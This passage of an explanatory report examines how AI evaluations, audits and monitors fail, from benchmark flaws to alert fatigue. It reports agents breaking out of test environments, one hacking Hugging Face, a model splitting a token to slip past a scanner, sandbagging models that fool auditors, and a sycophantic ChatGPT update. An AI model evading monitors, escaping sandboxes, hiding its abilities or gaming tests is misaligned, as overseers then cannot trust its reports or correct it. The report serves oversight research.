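| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
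| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro already had generous budgets, which the study less than doubled. HealthBench scores hardly changed with more than 600 times the tokens. A short budget would therefore make little difference to the results of a medical test of this kind but a large difference to those of a mathematical one, and a developer can't tell which applies without trying a larger budget at least once.

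The two hacking benchmarks matter more for safety. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack with 32 steps, and three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The final scores on these tests are lower bounds on what the models can do, and an evaluator who stopped at a tenth of the budget would have reported even lower scores.

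McFadyen and colleagues also found that a fixed token budget can become more misleading as models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models mostly stopped gaining early, while later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. Newer models also solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. So if a developer has no time to set a new budget and reuses last year's, the test may understate the new model's abilities by more than it understated the old one's. It would run without errors and show a modest improvement, and the staff would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

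Allowing several answers raised scores on all five non-cyber benchmarks. From the first submission to the best cumulative result, scores rose by a factor of 1.11 on FrontierMath and 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, extra submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. The scoring was generous, because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Such scoring would be misleading for a doctor who has to act on one answer, but it is more reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

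*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model, Model E, that hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In the paper's simulations of a range of token budgets, much larger ones barely raised the success rate. The model may have been spending its tokens unproductively, though an evaluator looking at the logs would naturally blame the limit.

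Evaluators can also wrongly conclude that a model can't make use of a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on attack and defence tasks and found that DeepSeek v4 Pro gained almost nothing on Cybench from a larger budget. The paper warns against drawing that conclusion, because the model's run had a low cap, which left little to compare. In the same paper, larger budgets generally helped with attacks but didn't meaningfully improve defence, where success depended more on finding the right records. If that pattern is common, cutting budgets will distort tests of dangerous abilities more than tests of protective ones.

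These researchers varied the model's working time, but not the time people had to design the test, choose the tasks or read the transcripts. Nobody in the studies was racing to meet a release date. Still, a token budget requires money and machine time, so it is one of the easier things for a rushed developer to cut.

### Audits with a planted defect

The researchers above didn't know how capable each model really was, so they could only compare one measurement with another. In a planted-defect audit, one group trains a fault into a model and another tries to find it, so the correct answer is known from the start.

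In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an early example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how training rewards it, and then to conceal this aim. Four teams of people who didn't know the aim investigated the model with a set of auditing tools, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but a test with one model and four teams can't show how well an audit would find other faults. It is also hard to reuse people as auditors once they know the hidden aim.

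*AuditBench* used an AI agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and opposing AI regulation when specific laws come up. They trained each behaviour into copies of Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either made-up documents about a model with that behaviour or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, making a milder and a tougher version of each, for a total of 56.

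The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write up to 25,000 tokens during each investigation and then had to make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for every model and set of tools.

The auditing agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Outside the usual chat format, its output was more likely to reveal what it had learned. When the auditing agent had to run the same technique itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because it never tried the technique in two thirds of the audits where it could have.

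Some tools made the audits worse. Petri, an automated auditing program, ran scenarios from its default list and gave the agent summaries of the results. The agent's overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It became better at noticing a model that defers to users even when they are wrong (41 successes out of 64, up from 17) but worse at noticing one that withholds information to protect animals (37, down from 60). When the agent had the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in many audits it followed up ideas from Petri about unrelated kinds of misconduct. A team with no time to design its own audit might well run a standard tool on its default settings. These results suggest that the tool's output could then replace some of the questions the auditors would otherwise ask.

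How the developers had trained the model mattered even more. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools on one kind of model risks "building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets". A developer that tested its audit only on the easy models would expect it to succeed about half the time, but if its own model resembled the hard ones, the audit would succeed less than a quarter of the time.

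A failed audit in *AuditBench* is silent because the agent always submits ten predictions. In nearly two thirds of the chat-only audits all ten were wrong, but a reader who didn't know the planted behaviour would have seen a complete list either way. Even a successful list may contain nine wrong predictions that somebody would have to investigate. Repeating the audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because the failures are concentrated in particular models. In one group, chat alone exposed the planted opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits, while two of the better tools found it in 15 of 16. At the chat-only rate, three audits would have only about an 18% chance of finding it.

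A developer's audit could do better or worse than these figures. A stronger auditing agent might find more. But behaviours that researchers plant may leave clearer traces than those that develop during ordinary training, and the agent had the advantage of knowing there was something to find.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by mixing harmless models with models that sandbag, meaning they hide how capable they are. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two did much worse on certain tests than they were able to, and the other three behaved in odd but harmless ways. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, under time limits meant to imitate a real testing exercise.

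In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours, about a week of full-time work for the whole team. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model they didn't flag was hiding its ability. In a second phase they had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

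An earlier trial lasted 40 person-hours and used simpler models. The auditors mostly succeeded, but still missed one of the two sandbaggers. These three results do not isolate the effect of auditing time, because the difficulty of the models and the permitted methods also changed. Taylor and colleagues also caution that ten models and a single team of auditors are too few to give reliable detection rates, and that a model deliberately trained to fool auditors may be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident.

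In the experiment, a week of skilled work, with time beforehand to prepare the methods, wasn't enough to tell two faulty models from three harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues note that, outside such games, models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it.

### An outside review of a published safety case

Auditors may also examine a developer's argument that its model is safe, instead of the model itself. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case on the risk that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro might scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims its developers didn't intend. They argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation. They then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

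In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using a method from other safety-critical industries. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests, but found substantial gaps.

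Some of these were gaps in definition. The published case does not specify how much damage counts as "severe harm". Nor does it specify whether "internal deployment" means a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. It is also unclear whether the "model" includes the tools and long-term memory that staff might connect to it. Each of these affects what the model could do and how many people would be watching it.

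The main dispute is over whether causing severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls without any stealth and did its damage before anyone could stop it.

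How much this weakens DeepMind's argument depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind leaves undefined. Barrett and colleagues set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. CrowdStrike's losses, estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, exceed the financial threshold, but Knight Capital's do not. In other work, DeepMind has described severe harms as ones that significantly harm humanity, so it could argue that neither accident qualifies. The CrowdStrike example still shows that an AI with access to the right update system might cause great damage without hiding anything for long.

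The reviewers went on to develop three longer counter-arguments:

- The tests can't establish that the model lacks the dangerous abilities. They cover a narrow range of tasks, some overlap with one another, and DeepMind didn't prove that the model was trying its best.
- Human oversight of an AI is a poor match for oversight of employees. An AI can work faster than people and produce more than they can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.
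- Testing the finished product is insufficient for a system this dangerous. In aviation, medicine and nuclear power, companies must also show that their development process and organisation are sound.

The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the stealth and awareness tasks DeepMind had designed. They thought the same results only weakly supported the claim the safety case relied on, that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

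Readers should allow for the fact that the reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write their own safety cases. They also held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues don't include a response from the company in their main text.

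A hurried reviewer could probably have found some of this. Missing definitions are noticeable on a first reading, and Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for more information. Searching for counter-examples, checking whether the cited sources supported the premise and assessing each test took much longer. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible for companies under pressure to release their products.

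### Broken tests and the direction of their errors

Evaluators in a hurry often use an existing benchmark because someone else has already written and checked it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten well-known benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had faulty tasks, with problems such as shortcuts or impossible requirements, and seven had scoring that could mark failures as successes or the reverse. All ten had shortcomings in how their developers reported the results, and in eight cases they didn't acknowledge known weaknesses in the design.

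τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking alone. The scoring checks only that the booking is unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the files containing the tests and score 100% without completing any work.

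Both faults inflate scores, and people often assume that inflated scores are the dangerous kind of error. That depends on what the test measures.

| What the test measures | If the score is too high | If the score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability, such as hacking | False alarm | False assurance |
| Good conduct, such as refusing or following rules | False assurance | False alarm |

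The empty agent in τ-bench belongs in the lower row because it gets credit for obeying rules it never read. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, belongs in the upper row. Its scoring counted one type of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had not run. This overstated the agents' success by 32.5%. A developer relying on the benchmark would have thought its model more dangerous than it was, and might have delayed a release or added unnecessary restrictions. Either would be a real setback, especially for a company in a race, but neither would leave anyone exposed to a danger they thought they had ruled out.

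OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, had the opposite fault. Some of its tasks relied on live websites, and when the owners redesigned them, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section stopped working. Zhu and colleagues found that this understated a leading agent's performance by 28 percentage points. The benchmark worked when it was released and broke later, like the safety valve in the earlier example. Here the error only understated a mostly useful skill, but the same fault in a test of hacking would make a capable model look safe, and the error would tend to grow each time a team reused the old test to save time.

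People are also less likely to catch errors that reassure them. If a model scores badly on a benchmark its developer would like to advertise, the developer has a good reason to check whether the test is at fault. The developer has less reason to question a low score on a test of a dangerous ability, because that score is good news and allows the model to be released.

The history of SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. The benchmark tests whether models can fix real software faults, and OpenAI created it in 2024 to improve on an older one. Some of the older tests rejected correct solutions, and some task descriptions were too vague, so the scores could understate what models could do. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company had software engineers review 1,699 tasks to remove such problems, with three independent experts on each, and kept 500.

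In February 2026 OpenAI announced that many faults had survived. It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected many working solutions.

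The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI selected because its model struggled with them, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Because the audit started from failed tasks, it could find little except faults that lowered scores. Zhu and colleagues had already pointed out in July 2025 that some of the tests were too lenient, and so could raise scores. They cited earlier work in which 5.2% of the tasks accepted incorrect solutions, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong.

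The overly strict tests stayed in the benchmark for more than a year after a review meant to remove them, and at least seven months passed between the first public warnings about lenient tests and OpenAI's decision to stop using the benchmark. The original review was reasonably careful, with three experts on every task. The later audit had more reviewers per task and, more importantly, a record of 64 attempts by a capable model, which reviewers could use to decide where to look.

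OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a temporary replacement. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too. NeuronFeed is a minor news site, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, it may also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro by nearly doubling the token budget. A model can't pass a test that rejects correct answers, however many tokens it uses, so the flat scores would reflect the benchmark's faults as much as the models' limits.

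Some faults of this kind are easy to find. Running an agent that does nothing takes minutes and would have exposed the problem with the airline tasks in τ-bench. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated check in which language models compare a benchmark's instructions with its official solutions. In one task, the instructions were to find all the genes that met a certain condition, but the official solution dropped two samples with no mention of it. All five models caught the discrepancy, which human experts had missed. A rushed team could run a check like this, but it can only find contradictions within existing tasks. It would not flag the forty blunt requests, because each request is clear and its expected answer is correct.

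## Observation: monitors and their reviewers under load

An evaluation or audit gives one result, but a monitor keeps producing alerts for people to read. A flood of alerts is a visible failure at first, and how long it stays visible depends on how people handle the queue. AI companies have published little on this, mostly accounts of their own systems. Hospitals, security teams and refineries have dealt with too many alarms for much longer.

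### A thousand alerts in five months

The most detailed public figures on an AI monitor in daily use come from OpenAI's March 2026 post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the sessions in which AI agents write code for OpenAI's staff. This includes the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts.

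*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) relays the results. The monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were red-teaming the system, and these went to people for review. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes cases such as coherent scheming. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, gives the same figures.

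A thousand alerts in five months is only about seven a day. OpenAI's 30-minute figure is the time within which the monitor rates a finished session, before a person reads the alert.

The queue is short partly because of the threshold OpenAI sets for human review. OpenAI describes three kinds of misbehaviour as common, though "common" here means less than 1% of traffic: getting round restrictions, misreporting what the agent did, and hiding doubts from the user. If even 0.1% of 20 million sessions involved one of them, that would be 20,000 sessions, twenty times the number that people reviewed. Leaving minor cases to software is sensible, but a small change in what counts as "moderate" could then greatly change the reviewers' workload.

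A low count of alerts can mean that little went wrong, or that the monitor missed most of what did. We need a separate estimate of the share of incidents the monitor catches to tell which. Dividing the number of genuine alerts by that share gives the total number of genuine incidents. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 alerts were genuine (a made-up figure, since many came from red-teaming).

| Share of genuine incidents the monitor catches | Genuine incidents in total | Incidents missed |
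|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 100 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 19,600 |

The reviewers would have the same 400 genuine alerts in front of them in every row.

The zero at the highest level is just as hard to interpret, for much the same reason as a perfect test score. What it shows depends on the share of scheming sessions the monitor catches. A monitor that catches half would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so zero alerts would be good evidence against five or more. If it catches a tenth, zero alerts would be similarly good evidence only against about 28 or more, since it would miss 28 in a row about 5% of the time. These calculations also assume that the monitor's chance of catching a session is independent of the others, but a model that finds a way round a monitor can use it again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes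 a case in which a scanner blocked a model because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments and joined them later, which kept the scanner from detecting it.

OpenAI has published several results relevant to the share of misbehaviour its monitor catches, but none is an estimate for real traffic. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, along with others they hadn't reported. This suggests that it catches conspicuous misbehaviour, but employees can only report what they notice. The monitor also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to slip sabotage into OpenAI's code. Shapiro reports that OpenAI concedes that this test is unrealistically easy in many ways, and that it can't yet confidently say how much the monitor misses in open-ended use.

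In a later case, OpenAI paused access to a model built to work alone for very long periods because it had misbehaved during internal use. OpenAI then built a new monitor and replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged all the misses to be low-severity. It gives no percentage, and a replayed model doesn't always misbehave in the same way again. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on the machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. Someone judging by what the model attempted might have rated it as more severe.

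The last result is a reconstruction of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had first used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting that kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident.

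The monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to that breach. They covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's earlier monitoring did not extend to every training run or other use of a model with tools. The thousand alerts therefore came from only part of what the company's models were doing.

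### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping an isolated test environment, hijacking a website or trying to get round a monitor. The incidents had happened in recent months, in internal testing and in the real world. The sources expected the total to grow.

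The number is hard to interpret. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some of the testing resembled red-teaming. Most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm. Mills doesn't divide the total between the two companies, or between tests and real use. It's also unclear how many incidents a monitor flagged at the time and how many were found only when somebody searched old records.

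Mills also points out that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small rate of misbehaviour can produce a large count. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test whose tasks couldn't be solved any other way. At that rate, it would take about 1.3 million runs to produce 20,000 incidents. Most testing isn't designed to elicit this behaviour, so the true rates and totals could be very different.

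People now have to review these incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that OpenAI expects the review to take several months. At 200 alerts a day, the reviewers in the earlier queue example would need 150 days to read 30,000 incidents, even if no new ones arrived.

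This may differ from the alert flood in that example. If many of the incidents came from old records, nobody was alerted when they happened, so the failure was silent until the companies looked, and only then did the overload begin. A rushed developer that improves its monitor should expect something similar, since a better monitor may at first create more work than its reviewers can do. The developer might then be tempted to blame the new monitor.

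### A rule that makes a backlog expensive

In most queues, the AI keeps working while an alert goes unread, and the backlog does the company no harm unless one of the alerts turns out to matter. A rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026 changes this for the most serious alerts.

Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

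OpenAI requires this monitoring for tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a later model that may have critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

Suppose the people on call need 20 minutes to show that an alert is false, and three alerts arrive at once. They clear the first in time, but they would need until minute 40 to clear the second and minute 60 to clear the third, so both of those runs have to stop at minute 30. The researchers who own the runs will want to know why, and expensive chips will sit idle. The overload becomes a problem for management within half an hour, whereas in an ordinary queue it might have gone on for weeks.

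The interruptions also give people a reason to weaken the rule. They could raise the threshold for the highest level, reclassify a troublesome type of alert as moderate, or agree on exceptions for important runs. Any of these would end the interruptions, and some might be justified. OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards for long-running models as deliberately conservative, and has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". The safeguards may well be as strong as before, but to check, an outsider would need to know what share of misbehaviour they caught before and after the tuning. The rule also does nothing about misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't flag.

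An early test of the new arrangements came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its August improvements.

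Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), this failure led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. If the alert had the highest priority, the pause came about two hours late.

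None of the accounts suggests that the reviewers had too much to read. A single alert reached a person quickly, but the response still failed, apparently because people had expected a machine to act. The failure was visible within hours. In response, OpenAI permanently ended the run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

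### Alarms that are usually false

Hospitals provide some of the best records of what happens when alarms are too frequent. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most of the more than 2.5 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones still came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers judged 88.8% of the 12,671 alarms they checked for irregular heart rhythms to be false.

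Almost nine in ten of those heart-rhythm alarms were false, so a nurse who ignored one would usually be right. If false alarms are spread evenly, a nurse who ignored ten would have about a 70% chance of ignoring at least one true alarm. Alarm fatigue, the hospital name for alert fatigue, tends to follow. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure responses, so their figures show how strong the temptation to ignore alarms is, but not how often nurses do it. Everyone on a ward like this can hear that there are too many alarms, yet the excess had become normal.

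Computer security teams have a similar problem. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 practitioners in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The practitioners complained of very high rates of false alarms. Closer questioning showed that many of these were what the paper calls benign triggers, where the alarm correctly detected what it was set to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The sample is small, and the 99% reflects practitioners' perceptions rather than a measured rate.

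Alerts with benign causes are probably common at AI companies, because an agent assigned to hack a practice target will do many things that look like a real attack. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI detected a scan of the company's internal research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scan to a hacking evaluation and that on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. The responders had what looked like an innocent explanation for a true alarm, which is enough to explain the advice even if staff weren't overloaded.

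Some floods of alarms are too short for habit to play much part. In July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed Texaco's oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed about five hours later. HSE found in its 1997 report that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Staff had been pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The operators must have noticed the flood of alarms, but the valve reading that would have explained it was wrong and looked normal.

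HSE also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A rule like OpenAI's would have required a shutdown, since nobody at the refinery could have shown within 30 minutes that the alarms were false. Noticing a failure protects people only if somebody has the time and authority to stop the operation.

People also perform worse when there is seldom anything to find, so cutting the number of alarms may not solve the problem. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had got used to finding nothing and gave up the search sooner.

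Researchers have disputed how much of this is a failure to see. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers take back their last answer and found that the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that many had pressed "no" out of habit and realised it a moment later. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. Reviewing long records of an AI's work is probably more like these harder searches, although none of the experiments used text.

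These records suggest how a flood of alerts becomes a silent failure, although none of the studies followed a single team through the whole process. At first, reviewers notice that they can't keep up, and they complain. If nothing changes, they begin to judge each alert by how similar ones turned out. Most of those were harmless, so a quick dismissal is nearly always correct, and each correct dismissal makes the next seem safer. Eventually they may close alerts almost as fast as they arrive, which keeps the queue short and makes the team look well staffed.

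The visible stage could last a day or many years. Intensive care units have had too many alarms for decades, and the people who hear them still know it, but they lose the ability to tell from an alarm alone whether it is one of the few that matter. A company could measure this loss in its own reviewers by slipping known-positive examples into the queue and counting how many they dismissed, since the length of the queue doesn't measure it.

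### When an AI model reads first

At OpenAI, people now see only what several layers of software pass on to them. A detector applies the same test to the last token of the day as to the first, so an increase in activity uses more computing power but doesn't make the first check less reliable through fatigue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. Managers will certainly notice a bill of that size, and a rushed developer might reduce it by checking fewer sessions or using a cheaper model. Unless somebody measures the effect, the monitor's reports could look the same afterwards.

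Screening by an AI may also protect people from the rare-target effect, which depends on how often they see a real case rather than how often one occurs. In the first row of the earlier table, if there were 500 genuine incidents in 20 million sessions, a person reading sessions at random would find one in every 40,000. If the AI passes on 1,000 sessions and 400 of them contain genuine incidents, people will find an incident in 40% of the sessions they read, so they have no reason to get used to finding nothing.

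This helps least with the most serious alerts. There were none at the highest level in the five months to March, so the first real one would have gone to people who had never handled one. Red-teaming can give reviewers practice, as long as they don't know in advance that an alert comes from an exercise.

An AI reviewer can make the same mistake every time. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI looked for similar ones. Mediafax reports that it found more cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route, and that the monitor hadn't flagged all of them at the expected severity. OpenAI also found that some alerts had been misinterpreted. An agent's failure to get the information it sought was taken as a sign that it hadn't left the test environment, even though it had sent requests to outside services. A tired human reviewer might make that mistake on one alert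 and catch it on the next, but a monitor with a faulty criterion will repeat it until someone corrects the criterion. These cases don't add to a backlog, because they never reach human reviewers.

People can still dismiss alarms out of habit wherever they make the final decision. In OpenAI's safeguards for long-running models, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user also wants the work finished. After a dozen false alarms, a busy engineer may well let the session continue without reading the next alert, as a nurse might silence a patient monitor. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but a low count can also mean that incidents were missed.

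OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. That would take tired or hopeful people out of the decision, but in September the automatic stop itself failed. The people watching had relied on it. A drill with a harmless planted alert might have shown them beforehand that it didn't work.

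## AI incidents: how long failed safety measures went unnoticed

OpenAI's alert of 20 September reached a person within 18 minutes. Other failures at AI companies have gone unnoticed for days, weeks or months. Bajaj tried to estimate how often AI failures are silent, meaning that every measurement in use looks normal while the system fails.

### How many incidents are silent

Bajaj labelled 50 incidents in which AI products failed. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns at companies, because some kinds of failure had few public examples, although the abstract describes all 50 as real. The other 36 come from court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press. Bajaj classed 19 of those 36 (53%) as silent.

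| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Integration between the model and other software | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Evaluation, where the tests or monitoring are at fault | 5 | 5 | 30 days |
| Infrastructure, such as servers running out of memory | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Drift, where a model's behaviour changes unannounced | 4 | 2 | 5 days |

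The evaluation failures come closest to failed safety measures, and they took by far the longest to find. But Bajaj treats them as silent by definition, so the count of five silent failures out of five is an assumption, not a finding. (The abstract applies that definition to a different class, operational failures, for which Bajaj has only composites.) Without these five, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents, or 45%, are silent.

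The labels are mostly one person's judgement. An outside engineer sorted 20 of the incidents into classes and agreed with Bajaj every time, but didn't assess whether each failure was silent. The sample also includes a silent failure of accounting software rather than AI. The British Post Office's Horizon system began operating in 1999, and its faulty accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters.

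The meaning of "silent" also shifts. Bajaj defines a silent failure as one that takes weeks or months to discover. Yet eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures are classed as silent, and the median time to detection for all 13 is three days, so at least two of the eight must have been found within three days. Bajaj also counts a March 2023 change in GPT-4's behaviour as silent because no monitoring alert fired, although developers spotted it after about a week. The 53% is probably best read as the share of incidents that people found without an automatic alarm, and some of those failures were obvious to anyone using the product.

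Bajaj's sample leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, which makes silent failures look rarer than they are. It also leaves out minor faults that staff saw at once and fixed without telling anyone, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. There is no way to tell which error is larger.

The public record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* relays Mackenzie Arnold's view that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. California requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but they can file those reports privately.

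Most of the sample is about products that went wrong, and only some is about the safety measures meant to catch the problems. A few well-documented cases at AI companies are more useful for studying these measures.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

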